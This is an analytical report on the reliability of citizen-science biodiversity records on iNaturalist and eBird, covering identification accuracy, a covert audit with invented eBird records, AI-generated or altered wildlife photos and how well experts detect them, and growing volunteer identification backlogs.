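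Checks by outside experts suggest that the validators' leniency, if there is any, doesn't distort the average much. The 50 experts in Western Australia found that 97% of Research Grade plants were correctly identified, the same as in iNaturalist's best round, even though the state has about 11,000 native plant species and no complete flora. Of the wrong names, 83% were in the right genus and 96% in the right family, so most would have little effect on a study that counts orchids as a group. However, the experts added their identifications on iNaturalist, so they could probably see the existing names too.

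An earlier comparison gave a slightly lower figure. In 2017, iNaturalist collected over 3,000 identifications from experts, and 92% of the sampled records agreed with them, according to its *Identification quality experiment update*. The calculation assumed that the experts were always right, but users pointed out that experts sometimes make mistakes.

Identifications of eBird photos seem to be similarly accurate. Researchers who checked more than 104,000 eBird photos from Argentina found that 97% had the correct name, though accuracy was much lower for some species. This is weak evidence about eBird as a whole, since few of its observations have a photo to recheck.

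### What the validators never check

When the photo is real, volunteers who agree on a name are usually right. The error rate for Research Grade records is probably a few percent at most overall, but it can be many times higher for rare species, some fungi and species recorded in unexpected places. This evidence is good enough to answer the first of the factual questions that divide the three views.

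All of these experiments test only whether the name fits the photo, which they treat as genuine. They would therefore miss an error like the Brazilian oriole that an AI tool made to look like a blackbird. If that record had carried the blackbird's name and entered the sample, a careful validator could have confirmed the name, and iNaturalist would have scored it as correct. The same would happen to a convincing generated picture of a common garden spider. Expertise in birds or spiders would make a correct score more likely, because the validator would recognise the species shown.

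A validator might still notice something odd about an image, but the samples are too small to measure how often that happens. Users had flagged only about two per million iNaturalist images for AI use. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 images would most likely contain no AI images. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the sample would contain only about two.

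## Whether plausibility filters stop invented records

Measuring how many fakes a platform accepts requires submitting records known to be false and counting how many get in. Streby, of the University of Toledo, and three anonymous coauthors did this on eBird in 2017 without telling the Cornell Lab, and published the results as a preprint in August 2026. They supported their invented records only with text, as most eBird users do with real ones.

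### 196 invented birdwatchers

The team registered 196 eBird users, four for each US state except Hawaii. They originally wanted to know whether eBird treats people differently by region, sex or race, so they chose names that Americans tend to associate with White or Black men or women.

To make each account look ordinary, the team gave it a list of 50 to 100 common birds supposedly seen before joining, then submitted four to six checklists between January and May. For each checklist, they picked a popular birdwatching site near the state's largest city, found a real user's report from the past few days, and copied about three-quarters of the species. They also copied details such as distance walked and party size. They entered an X for each species instead of a number, so the audit did not test the filters' limits on counts.

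In April or May, each account submitted one more checklist that included a single bird just outside the filter's limits. One reported a Fox Sparrow on May 9 in Delaware County, Ohio, where the filter's season for that species ended in the first week of May. When eBird's software asked for details, the team entered one of four short phrases, such as "Saw Well" or "Clearly Observed". If a reviewer emailed, the team sent a standard reply. For a Golden-crowned Kinglet, they would have written that they saw the bird up close and that it had a tiny body and a golden crown.

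The team checked which records were in the public database in October 2017, again a year later, and finally in January 2020, when they deleted them all.

### What eBird accepted

| Type of invented record | Submitted | Left after exclusions | Accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 19,296 | 19,295 | 19,295 | 100% |
| Slightly unexpected | 195 | 93 | 27 | 29% |

The first result follows almost directly from eBird's design, since the filters pass anything within their limits. Alexander Lin-Moore, the critic who commented on the preprint by Streby and colleagues, says the team could have learned this by asking eBird's administrators. But reviewers can also reject expected records later, and asking would not have shown how often they reject invented ones. If reviewers had removed even one in 1,000, the team would have lost about 19 records, but it lost none in more than two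 and a half years. Apparently nobody noticed that 196 new users from all over the country were reporting from a few internet addresses, either.

The 29% figure (27 out of 93) is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%, and that range accounts only for sampling error.

The two rates can be combined to estimate how much of a mixed stream of invented records would get in. If 94% of the inventions were expected, as with ordinary eBird submissions, the calculation would be:

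share accepted = (0.94 × 1) + (0.06 × 0.29) ≈ 0.96

So about 96% would pass. A careful faker could get more through, since 99% of the audit's own submissions were expected. Someone who picked species at random from a world list would get far fewer through, but anyone can use eBird's public maps and checklists to pick plausible species.

The data are nine years old, and the 29% is more likely to be out of date than the 100%. eBird has recruited many more reviewers since then, and reviewers may now be quicker or stricter, but the rule for expected records has not changed. In 2025 the Vermont Center for Ecostudies wrote that birding relies mostly on trust and that nobody will doubt a report of a Northern Cardinal at a feeder.

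### The 102 missing records

The University of Toledo's institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on people, ordered Streby to destroy all data gathered after the team had emailed a reviewer. To comply, the team excluded 102 of the 195 unexpected records, probably the ones that reviewers had asked about. Of the remaining 93, 27 were accepted without any questions and 66 were not accepted. Streby and colleagues write that 34% of the unexpected records received no apparent scrutiny for months, which also comes to 66 of the 195.

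If so, the 93 are not a representative sample, because they include only records that reviewers decided without contacting the observer or never decided. The 29% therefore doesn't reflect contact with observers, one of the reviewers' main tools. The miss rate for all 195 could be anywhere from 14%, if reviewers refused all 102 missing records, to 66%, if they accepted every one. The estimate for the mixed stream would barely change, staying between 95% and 98%, because expected records make up most of the stream.

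The team also could not tell whether a reviewer had rejected one of the 66 or had never opened it. Lin-Moore credits eBird's checks with catching most of the flagged fakes, but some may just have been awaiting review. A false record stays out of the public data either way, but a neglected queue also keeps out any true sightings in it.

### The dispute with Cornell

In the first version of the preprint, Streby and colleagues wrote that members of the Cornell Lab and Cornell University had falsely accused Streby of unlawful behaviour and research misconduct in 2019, and that seven years of investigation, arbitration and appeals followed. The second version, posted less than three weeks later, omits that passage but still says that the review board's order came shortly after Cornell had made misconduct allegations and threatened legal action. The three anonymous authors say they fear retaliation.

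This is one side's account, and the Cornell Lab does not appear to have replied publicly to the preprint. Lin-Moore, who wrote the most detailed critique, calls the preprint a "conspiratorial screed" and objects that its eleven pages of discussion rest on four numbers. Streby answered that the critique was shooting the messenger and promised to tell the whole story later.

The dispute is a good reason to be wary of the preprint's interpretations, which include a comparison of eBird to Orwell's Ministry of Truth, but less of a reason to doubt its counts. The 100% agrees with eBird's own description of its filters, but the 29% has no such support, and outsiders can't recheck it now that the team has deleted the records. Kelling, Yu and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Emergent Filters* that eBird retains all records, their flags and their review history. If that includes records that users later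 delete, the Cornell Lab could check the 29% and find out what happened to the missing 102.

### Was it ethical?

The audit deceived volunteers who had not agreed to take part. Streby and colleagues reply that researchers often audit websites with false submissions, for example to detect discrimination against rideshare passengers, and that these audits can't work if the platform knows about them. They also argue that the reviewers were not research subjects, because the study collected no information about them as individuals. According to the preprint, a university investigation committee later found that the review board had made a mistake. Lin-Moore finds it extraordinary to claim that a study built on deceiving volunteers needed no ethical review.

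Reviewers probably spent little time on the records. Kelling's figures imply an average of about 30 seconds per record, so 195 records would take about an hour and 40 minutes, plus the time spent on emails. A more serious problem is that over 19,000 false records stayed in a public scientific database until 2020, and anyone who downloaded the data before then may still have them. The team limited the damage by leaving out counts and spreading the records over many species and places. The whole set was about one in 25,000 of the half a billion observations eBird had by March 2018.

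eBird can now hide all the records of an account that breaks its rule against invented sightings. That would discourage another researcher from repeating the audit without permission, but it would do little against a faker who isn't caught.

### Would true sightings have done any better?

Streby and colleagues estimated that eBird accepts at most 29% of true but unexpected sightings. They submitted no true sightings, so the estimate depends on reviewers treating real and invented sightings alike, which is doubtful for several reasons.

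Reviewers can also judge a record by the quality of its notes. eBird tells observers not to write only "Seen well", which is almost exactly what the invented birdwatchers did. A real observer can describe the bird, explain how they ruled out similar species, and often attach a photo. Reviewers may also know the observer. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies quotes a Cornell handbook that lets reviewers ask for less evidence of minor rarities from people who regularly document their birds well. Reviewers didn't know the audit's accounts, which had about six checklists each.

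eBird's own figures are also hard to square with a 29% ceiling. To validate 57% of the records they evaluated, as Kelling reported, while accepting no more than 29% of the true ones, reviewers must have accepted false records more often than true ones. The ceiling could hold for all unexpected records, including those nobody evaluated, but only if reviewers never got to about half of them. In 2010, according to Kelling and colleagues, the filters flagged 720,000 observations and reviewers marked only 10,800 of them (1.5%) as invalid, though some of the others may still have been waiting.

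The audit probably shows how eBird treats true sightings reported with little detail. A beginner who sees a late Fox Sparrow and writes only "saw well" looks just like one of the invented birdwatchers, so reviewers can't reject the fake record and accept the real one without asking for more information. Even then, a faker can look up the bird's field marks, as the team did for its standard replies.

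### What the filters were built for

Kelling and colleagues describe the main data-quality problem on eBird as observers' ability to identify birds correctly. For example, the American Tree Sparrow looks much like the Chipping Sparrow, and less experienced users in Jefferson County, New York, tended to report American Tree Sparrows too early in the fall. A filter can catch this mistake because the reports are for the wrong time of year.

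Reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes too. In 10,000 Birds' *An interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird reviewer*, Hosch says the reports that need follow-up include misidentified photos, descriptions that don't rule out other species, and a checklist timed at 1 a.m. that someone clearly made in daylight. Some observers also trust a wrong suggestion from Merlin, the Cornell Lab's identification app. Hosch can usually judge a record in seconds, which may be enough time to spot a misidentified bird in a photo but not to investigate whether the observer was really there.

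Giving unusual records more attention is a reasonable way to use scarce experts. Baker, Drury and colleagues reviewed 259 citizen science schemes and recommend a similar arrangement, in which software or community agreement verifies most records and experts examine the flagged ones.

When mistakes are honest, reports of a rare species deserve more suspicion than reports of a common one, even if the observer's skill is the same. As in the damselfly example, a few mistakes about a common species can produce as many false records of a rare one as there are true records. Streby and colleagues, however, call it nonsensical to doubt people when they report an unexpected bird and believe the same people when they report an expected one.

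This reasoning fails when someone makes records up. A faker chooses which species to report, so a species being common no longer suggests that the record is true. Common species are the obvious choice for a faker who wants to avoid attention.

### Rewarding agreement

Streby and colleagues make a stronger case that eBird makes it easier to report expected birds than unexpected ones, since only the unexpected ones require a note and a wait for review. According to the preprint, a Cornell Lab representative told the University of Toledo that some users report fewer birds than they saw because reviewers have "trained" them about what should be there. On its help pages, eBird tells users not to do this and asks them to recount if a high count is flagged, then keep the number if it is right.

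Submitting plausible records can also make an observer look more reliable. In an experiment, Kelling and colleagues estimated users' experience partly from how many of their records reviewers had rejected, and used the estimate to decide which unusual records needed review. This helped separate skilled birdwatchers from beginners who confuse sparrows. But an account that submitted only invented records of common birds would have no rejections, which would raise its estimated experience.

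The same experiment shows why stricter limits are not much of a solution. The local expert's filter for Jefferson County flagged about 750 observations. A stricter filter, based on how often people had reported each species at that time of year, flagged more than 3,000, which would have quadrupled the reviewers' work. It caught more out-of-season sparrows, but a fake checklist copied from a neighbour's list of the previous day would still have passed.

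In their preprint, Streby and colleagues overstate some of this system's effects. They say that when a filter changes, reviewers can't recover true records they had rejected earlier. But eBird says reviewers can't change anyone's records, and the Vermont Center for Ecostudies says a reviewer can accept an unconfirmed record later if better evidence arrives. Sightings are lost for good only if observers delete them, change them or never enter them.

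### How inventions can hide a decline

The Vermont Center for Ecostudies argues that a few errors among billions of records are unlikely to affect the models scientists build from them. This is probably right for scattered errors in a well-covered area. For example, if robins breed throughout a county, an invented record of a robin in a park there doesn't change the range map.

Trends are more vulnerable. A common measure is the share of checklists that include a species. Suppose a bird appears on 40% of checklists and then declines until it appears on only 20%, a fall of half. If some checklists are fake and go on reporting the bird at the old rate, the data will show a smaller fall:

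visible decline = (1 − share of fake checklists) × true decline

If 10% of checklists were fake, the 50% fall would look like 45%. That may not matter much nationally, because reaching 10% would take an enormous number of fakes, but it would take far fewer in places with few birdwatchers. Jefferson County had just over 6,000 checklists from 2003 to mid-2011, or roughly 700 a year. A program that posted one fake checklist a day there would produce about a third of the total, and a bird that had declined by half would seem to have declined by only a third. The audit's own accounts posted only about two checklists a month, so it does not show whether anyone would notice such an active account, though it does show that a faker could spread the work over nearly 200 accounts.

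The effect depends on how the faker chooses the birds. The audit's team copied recent checklists, so their invented records would have included a species less often if it had become scarcer. Someone who used a field guide or an old list of local birds would keep reporting species that were no longer there. If a bird had disappeared from a county, a single invented record could make it seem still present.

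Real eBird data do show declines. According to the University of Utah, JJ Horns, a former member of a research group there, found in 2018 that eBird trends matched those of the separate US Breeding Bird Survey to within 0.4%. Sun-Gazette's *Study shows how millions of sightings can unlock precision conservation* (2025) reports that Cornell Lab researchers used 36 million eBird observations of 495 species from 2007 to 2021 and found that North American birds were declining most severely where they should be thriving. These results count heavily against the claim by Streby and colleagues that eBird's models would probably look much the same if people submitted random observations. The filters also don't suppress declines, because their limits are maximums and a report of fewer birds than usual never triggers one. But both studies used data from before AI made fakes easy to produce, so they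 can't show how accurate the trends would remain if people submitted a large number of invented checklists.

Errors do the most damage when they mostly go in one direction. In *eBird data will never be reliable for some species*, Tony, an experienced birdwatcher who looks through new eBird photos almost every day, finds errors in 7% to 15% of photos of Sharp-shinned and Cooper's Hawks, which look alike. Most of the photos wrongly labelled Sharp-shinned Hawk show Cooper's Hawks, and the opposite mistake is much rarer. Tony argues that scientists can't correct for this in records without photos, because nobody can measure how large the error is. Gorleri and Areta (2022), in *Misidentifications in citizen science bias the phenological estimates*, found that misidentifications had distorted estimates of seasonal timing for two similar South American flycatchers. Invented records could introduce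 the same kind of bias if they consistently favour the birds that people expect to see.

McKelvey, Aubry and Schwartz (2008), in *Using anecdotal occurrence data for rare or elusive species*, describe three cases in which unverified sightings led to mistakes that mattered for conservation, and recommend stricter standards of evidence for rare animals. Aubry, Raley and McKelvey (2017), in *The importance of data quality for generating reliable distribution models*, found that a habitat model for the fisher, a forest carnivore, probably mixed in the habitat of the more common marten because it used unscreened records. eBird already applies stricter standards to birds that its filters treat as rare. A once-common species in decline doesn't get this protection until someone lowers its filter limit, and false reports can delay that by making the bird seem to be still there.

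Lowering the limit can also hide true records. When eBird rechecks old records, sightings from the years when the bird was common may now count as unexpected. Streby and colleagues point out that these records drop out of the public data until a reviewer accepts them again. If nobody does, a researcher could conclude that the bird had never lived there. They give no figures for how often this happens.

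## Whether experts can recognise generated and altered photos

An invented record on iNaturalist needs an image that naturalists will accept, while one on eBird can be text only. Specialists have caught several generated and altered images, and controlled tests give some idea of how many they might miss.

### How specialists caught the known fakes

Anderson noticed both of the generated mantises on iNaturalist by their anatomy. The first had impossible features, but the second, which Anderson wrote up in July 2026, was harder to fault. It showed a dead leaf mantis, one of a group of insects that resemble withered leaves. According to Ryan, Anderson had never seen that head shape, those antennae or those body patterns in the genus. Only someone who knows the genus well could use such clues, and they are ambiguous even to a specialist, because unfamiliar antennae could also belong to an undescribed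 species.

In November 2025, an image uploaded to a Scottish birding site excited birdwatchers on social media. It appeared to show a willow tit at a bird feeder in north-east Scotland, where the species is extremely rare. Alexander Lees, the ecologist who later led the commentary on AI images, saw that the feet and beak were deformed and recognised the image as a fake. Lees told Ryan that it was almost convincing enough to fool some ornithologists.

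Checks like these can come after publication. Campos, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the debate*, describe how a member of the public posted a photo online in 2020 of what looked like a small goblin shark on a Greek beach. Researchers included the sighting in a 2022 survey as a new record for the Mediterranean. Other specialists then pointed out problems with the gill slits, teeth and body proportions, and the researchers retracted the record in 2023. The photo is older than today's image generators, but the case shows that a single doubtful picture can get into a scientific paper before the right expert sees it.

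In each of these cases, the animal was rare or strange enough to attract a specialist, and the picture contained a mistake the specialist could see. Nobody knows how many fakes lacked one or the other. Lees and co-authors also used Gemini 3, Google's AI model, to generate a male red-winged blackbird from a written description. The only flaw they pointed out was that it might have fewer than the expected 12 tail feathers, which few identifiers would count on a common bird.

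### The oriole and the sparrow

Lees and co-authors also showed that an innocent edit can make a bird look like another species. They took a real photo of an epaulet oriole in Amazonian Brazil and asked Gemini to "make this look better". The result, which eBird reproduces in its guidance on AI images, was an almost perfect red-winged blackbird, a species from a different genus. Lees and co-authors expect that the image would fool both expert ornithologists and image-recognition software, but they did not test this.

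This demonstration is separate from the real blackbird record on iNaturalist. The Next Web and the Irish Examiner report that the photographer in the real case also asked an AI tool to make an oriole "look better", but Ryan, who describes both cases, writes only that the user had touched up an image in the same way. Some reported details of the real case may therefore come from the demonstration.

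None of these accounts explains how anyone discovered the altered record. The unlikely location probably helped. If the tool had given the oriole the features of another local bird, the location would not have raised suspicion.

eBird's guidance includes a smaller alteration of this kind. Someone ran a photo of a Grasshopper Sparrow through an AI enhancement tool, which removed the food from the bird's bill, invented a new lower bill, and added a dark stripe beside the throat. Many sparrows have that stripe, but Grasshopper Sparrows don't. eBird warns that even its curators could find such an image very hard to detect.

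A mistake in the feet, bill, feathers or background can expose a fully generated photo of a bird. An edited photo keeps most of the real bird and its surroundings, so there are fewer places to find a mistake. In the sparrow's case, the mistake also looks like a natural feature. Only the original photo would show the edit, so an expert who noticed the stripe might well decide that the observer had confused two species and replace the correct name with a wrong one.

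Photographers may not know they have made such a change. eBird warns that AI noise reduction can add false detail even at its default settings, and that upscaling (using software to enlarge a small picture) can replace real feather texture with one that looks painted.

### Tests with wildlife, X-rays and research images

Campos and colleagues generated nine wildlife images, including a hummingbird, a dead shark on a beach and a polar bear eating bamboo, and asked 621 people from universities and the general public to rate how real each one looked. Six of the nine had an average rating of about 4 out of 5, which meant "real but highly modified". A white leopard with horizontal stripes, an animal that does not exist, got the top rating from 82% of respondents, and only 21 people called it a fake. The respondents were not specialists. The survey also included no genuine photos, so it measured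 how readily people believed the generated images but not whether they could tell them from photographs.

Most tests of specialists come from medicine. The test most similar to judging an altered wildlife record is in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had ChatGPT reverse the scientific result in each of 52 published images while keeping the look of the original. The images were either photos of tumours or western blots (rows of bands that show how much of a protein a sample contains). Twenty-four researchers with doctorates and at least five years' experience judged the originals and the altered versions. On average they were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

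The researchers who judged the images labelled 38.5% of both the altered images and the originals as fakes, so their labels did not distinguish between the two. Luo and colleagues typically made 5 to 10 attempts at each image and discarded the failures, so the experiment tested experts against a careful forger. A birdwatcher who presses "enhance" once may produce an altered image that is easier to spot.

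Radiologists did better with X-rays that AI had generated from scratch. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries. Once they knew some of the images were synthetic, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy. Individual scores on the images made by ChatGPT ranged from 58% to 92%. The generated bones were often too smooth and the spines too straight.

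Before they knew the purpose of the study, the 17 radiologists rated the technical quality of 154 X-rays, half of them fake, and were then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. EMJ's *Radiologists Can Spot Fake Radiographs, But Not Always* reports that seven of them (41%) suspected that some images were AI-generated. This unwarned test is closer to an iNaturalist identifier's situation than the warned one, but it is in some ways easier, because fakes are much rarer on iNaturalist and nobody asks identifiers afterwards whether anything looked odd.

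Luo and colleagues' altered images were harder to recognise as fake than the generated X-rays, which fits the idea that small changes are harder to spot than fully generated images. But their study also used a newer image generator and different kinds of pictures, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in difficulty came from altering images rather than generating them from scratch.

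### Does expertise help?

Years of experience made no difference to the radiologists' accuracy. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* tested gastroenterologists on real, augmented and synthetic colonoscopy images. Their accuracy was 61.2% and did not differ significantly by level of training. They easily recognised images from an older kind of generator but struggled with those from diffusion models, a newer kind that produces more realistic anatomy.

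Specialised knowledge seemed to help in one case, where radiologists who specialise in bones and joints scored significantly higher than those from other specialties. Anderson's second mantis is similar evidence, because someone with only a general knowledge of insects would probably not have questioned its antennae. A naturalist may therefore have an advantage within a favourite family or genus, at least when the image contains an anatomical mistake. None of these experiments tested naturalists on the animals they know best, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

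Generated images of animals might also be easier to identify than those of other subjects. *AI Images vs. Real Photographs* compared six categories, including faces, cars and landscapes, and found that generated pets were among the easiest images to identify. But it described those pictures as still far from photorealistic, so the result may only apply to the generators it used.

A short course can make people more accurate, mainly by helping them recognise real images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 intelligence analysts half an hour of training. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall, and they correctly identified real images 14.2 points more often. If half of the images were real, their accuracy on fakes rose by only about 4 points. Similar training for iNaturalist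 volunteers might reduce false accusations against honest observers, but the volunteers might still miss most of the fakes they miss now.

### The cost of being suspicious

Tests of the general public also give mixed results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 web users on examples chosen to be difficult, and they were right 54% of the time. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found that more than 12,500 online quiz players were right 62% of the time.

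A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake: judging a fake to be real and judging a real photo to be fake. Two other studies report these separately. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people judged pictures of individuals and groups. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* describes an experiment with faces made by ChatGPT. The table compares their results with those of the researchers in Luo's test.

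| Test | Images | Fakes missed | Real images called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Portraits, full-body and group pictures | 24% | 26% |
| Luo and colleagues | Altered research images | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* | Faces made by ChatGPT | 80% | 38% |

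Even the best of these results would be hard to use on a platform where most photos are genuine. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 new images are fake and identifiers make mistakes at the rates in the first row. They would catch 76 of the fakes but wrongly flag 25,974 real photos, or about 340 for every fake caught. Following up every suspicion would overwhelm the identifiers and drive honest observers away.

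In practice, identifiers would act only when they were much surer than that, so they would miss more fakes. Some have relied on simple rules to decide which photos to check more closely. One participant in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* used to distrust photos that looked "too good to be genuine", but that rule would miss a deliberately mediocre spider photo generated by Gemini. Another suggested checking whether an observer's photos had suddenly improved, especially just after the release of a new AI model. That could expose someone who starts generating perfect pictures, but it could also flag an honest photographer who buys a better lens.

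Luo and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for biological inconsistencies instead of digital flaws. Good identifiers already do this, and it does not require knowing how the latest generator works. But reviewers will find no such inconsistencies if the picture shows an ordinary animal with correct anatomy.

### Why a second identifier may add little

Research Grade's requirement of two identifications sounds like a safeguard against one person's mistake. How much the second identifier helps depends on whether the two make their mistakes independently:

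share passing both = first person's miss rate × second person's miss rate on the fakes the first one missed

The examples below assume that each person working alone misses 30% of the fakes. The figures are invented to show how the result changes with the way people work.

| How the second person decides | Fakes the second misses, of those the first missed | Fakes that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, and all fakes are equally hard | 30% | 9% |
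| Independently, but half the fakes are easy (10% missed) and half are hard (50% missed) | 43% | 13% |
| Copies the first person half the time | 65% | 19.5% |
| Always copies the first person | 100% | 30% |

The second row matters because some images are much harder to identify than others. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, people correctly identified one generated picture 99% of the time and another only 32%. Two careful people will therefore tend to miss the same convincing fakes, even if they never see each other's answers.

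Identifiers on iNaturalist can see the names others have already given and can copy them, which makes fake photos harder to catch. Even two people who work independently may check only the species, not whether the photo is real.

The observer's own identification also counts as one of the two, so someone who uploads a fake and names it needs only one other person to agree. At a miss rate of 30%, 30% of such fakes would pass even if that person worked completely independently. At the miss rate in Luo's test, about 62% would. The 9% in the first row applies only when two people other than the observer must examine the picture.

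Extra viewers can help after a record has reached Research Grade, because anyone can flag an image as artificially generated, which hides it. If 68% of people mistake a generated picture for a photo, the chance that five people examining it independently would all do so is about 15%. Extra viewers therefore protect a surprising record that attracts many specialists much better than an ordinary one that nobody opens again.

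### What 1,400 flags can show

The roughly 1,400 AI flags on iNaturalist in July 2026, or 2.3 per million images, count only the images that somebody noticed. They can't show how common AI images are unless the share that people notice is also known:

flagged images = AI images × share noticed and flagged + real images flagged by mistake

If every flag were correct, the same 1,400 flags could mean very different things.

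| Share of AI images that people flag | AI images on the site | Per million images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,800 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 140,000 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 million | 2,300 |

The tests of human judgement can't show which row is right, because they measure how often people recognise a fake when asked to look. On iNaturalist, a person also has to open the picture, become suspicious and know that they can flag it. One participant in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* also suspected that people had flagged some genuine images.

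The total of 610 million is also a poor basis for a rate because many of those images predate today's generators. The share among recent uploads must be higher than among all images, but the published count doesn't show by how much.

The kinds of flag may be more informative than the total. Users had marked roughly 600 images as fully generated, leaving about 800 marked as over-manipulated. Lees thinks photographers who "beautify" real pictures are much more common than people who upload wholly generated ones. If altered images were ten times as common as generated ones, users would be flagging them at less than a seventh of the rate. That would fit the sparrow example, but some of the difference could come from users who notice that a photo is heavily sharpened and don't think it worth flagging.

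Lees and co-authors found several hundred suspect images across iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library and the Brazilian site WikiAves. *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* (Hawking, 2026) describes a "flood" of AI images on such platforms, but the commentary it quotes is more cautious. The known cases prove that AI images get onto these platforms, but neither those cases nor the flags show that there are many.

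### Du's search for suspicious records

Xinming Du's *Assistive AI and Data Manipulation in Citizen Science* counts eBird records in Brazil that make little ecological sense and compares their number before and after AI tools spread. This method doesn't involve examining pictures, and it could in principle reveal fakes that nobody had noticed.

Participants in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* quote the main results. Du found that records of rare species in implausible areas rose by 22%, while the share of these records flagged for expert review fell by 9.7 percentage points. Du also counted the first appearances of rare species in municipalities with little forest. These rose from 1,047 between 2017 and 2020 (262 a year) to 1,574 between 2021 and 2025 (315 a year), a 20% increase in the yearly average.

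The most striking example is the Harpy Eagle, a raptor that depends on unbroken lowland rainforest. Between 2017 and 2020, eBird had no records of it in municipalities with less than 5% forest cover. After 2020, eBird had several records from municipalities with less than 2% forest cover in the states of Maranhão and Piauí. Its filters flagged none of them for review.

These records may well be wrong, but they aren't necessarily AI fakes. As one participant pointed out, an observer doesn't need to generate a photo for a record that the filters don't flag. The fall in flagged records therefore makes fake photos a less likely explanation. The same participant sees many dubious eBird records elsewhere, and most have no photo, an unidentifiable one or one that clearly shows another species. Du's later period also begins in 2021, a year before image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion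 opened to the public.

Other changes could produce the same rise. More casual birdwatchers may have joined after the pandemic, and some may have trusted a wrong name from an identification app. AI would then have contributed to honest misidentifications rather than to fabrication. More checklists would also produce more first appearances, even if the share of mistakes stayed the same.

The eBird reviewer in Brazil who blamed imprecise locations cited a checklist from the city of Teresópolis. It had more than 100 species and a stated duration of one minute, but it covered a hike through several national and state parks. A real forest bird on such a list would appear to have been seen in the city. This could also explain some of the eagles, if visitors saw them in forest outside the municipality where they had started their checklist.

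Based on the participants' objections, eBird could check whether generated images explain the rise. It could count how many of the 1,574 first appearances came with a photo, then ask specialists to examine those photos and contact the observers. If most had no photo, generated images could not be the explanation.

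## Whether volunteer capacity keeps up with volume

Volunteers need time both to follow up doubtful photos and to confirm routine ones, and as of 2021 they seemed to have enough. *Identifying the identifiers* (Campbell, Barve and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 104 million iNaturalist records dating up to the end of 2021 and found that identification had kept pace with uploads. The median time for a record to reach Research Grade had fallen from over a year in 2011 to about four hours in 2021. But 28.4% of the records, or nearly 30 million, were still at Needs ID, and the most active 1% of participants, roughly 2,000 people, had made 75% of the identifications.

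### How a fast median can hide a backlog

The median wait for confirmed records can stay short while the backlog grows, because it leaves out records that are never confirmed. Suppose 100,000 records arrive every month, and volunteers confirm 60,000 within a day and another 10,000 over the following year, but never get to the other 30,000. The median wait for the 70,000 confirmed records is less than a day, yet the backlog grows by at least 30,000 a month.

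The backlog can also grow while identifiers keep pace. If they always settle 70% of new records, the remaining 30% is a larger number each year as uploads increase. The end date of the data may make confirmation look faster in 2021 than it was. A record from late 2021 had only weeks to reach Research Grade before the data ended, while one from 2011 had ten years. If Campbell and colleagues grouped records by upload date, the slowest confirmations are missing from the recent years.

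Identifiers also choose what to look at, and many start with the newest records. One participant in *Identifications taking longer*, an August 2025 forum thread, expected records past the first 10, 20 or 50 pages to be identified only by chance. Someone will therefore confirm a mallard in a city park within hours, while an obscure fly moves down the list.

More volunteers would clear only part of the backlog, because some photos don't show the features needed to identify the species. In *Community involvement in natural history*, Warburton, Ascher and colleagues (2025) asked 34 of iNaturalist's most active insect identifiers why so many insect records never get a species name. On average, they attributed 26% of the cases to features that photos are never likely to show, 25% to a shortage of identifiers and 19% to poor photos. These percentages are the identifiers' impressions rather than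 counts, and four of the 34 later became co-authors. If the percentages are roughly right, a shortage of identifiers explains about 6 million of the more than 25 million insect records that were at Needs ID at the end of 2024.

Other records need very little work. In Lynn Harper's *I'm getting a little burnt out on making IDs* (2022), an identifier in New England counted close to 1.8 million Needs ID records from the region. Around 750,000 already had a species name and needed one other person to agree or disagree. A participant in *Identifications taking longer* found 660 records of Jerusalem crickets in one Californian county that were stuck at genus because the species can't be told apart in most photos. Voting that the name couldn't be improved took two clicks per record, which was manageable for the county but less so for the 13,000 records in the whole state.

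### Uploads and the backlog since 2021

iNaturalist passed 6 million new records in a month for the first time in 2024. By October 2025, according to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, more than 6 million a month was normal, and about 400,000 people contributed each month.

iNaturalist's backlog seems to have grown faster than its total number of records. At the end of 2024, the site had nearly 60 million insect records, about a quarter of its total. Warburton and colleagues report that 58% of the insect records were Research Grade, down from 69% in 2011. For all other records, the 2024 figure was 67%. These percentages imply a backlog of around 85 million records at Needs ID, made up of about 25 million insect records and 60 million of the roughly 180 million others. That is nearly three times the backlog at the end of 2021, while the total number of records had a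 little more than doubled. The comparison is rough because the 2024 percentages leave out Casual records, which Campbell's total may include.

In early 2026, a participant in iNaturalist's *Blog Post Discussion*, a thread about a survey of identifiers, reported 33 million Needs ID records at genus level alone. The participant also read the site's statistics page as showing around 800,000 new records and 400,000 new community identifications, but didn't say over what period.

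Records also arrive in bursts. Each year, cities compete in the City Nature Challenge to record wildlife over a few days. In 2026, according to City Nature Challenge's *CNC 2026 Global Results Infographic* (2026), 106,354 people made just over 3 million observations, about half of what iNaturalist normally receives in a month. Only 27,642 people made identifications. When the organisers published the results, 40% of the records were Research Grade. That left 1.8 million records, or about 65 per identifier, although some, such as those of garden plants, could never become Research Grade.

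The quality of the records affects the work as much as their number. One identifier in *Identifications taking longer* tracked a challenge site, apparently Cochabamba in Bolivia, where the share of Research Grade records fell from 12% in 2023 to 7% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. The identifier said they had "wasted" about two months on its records.

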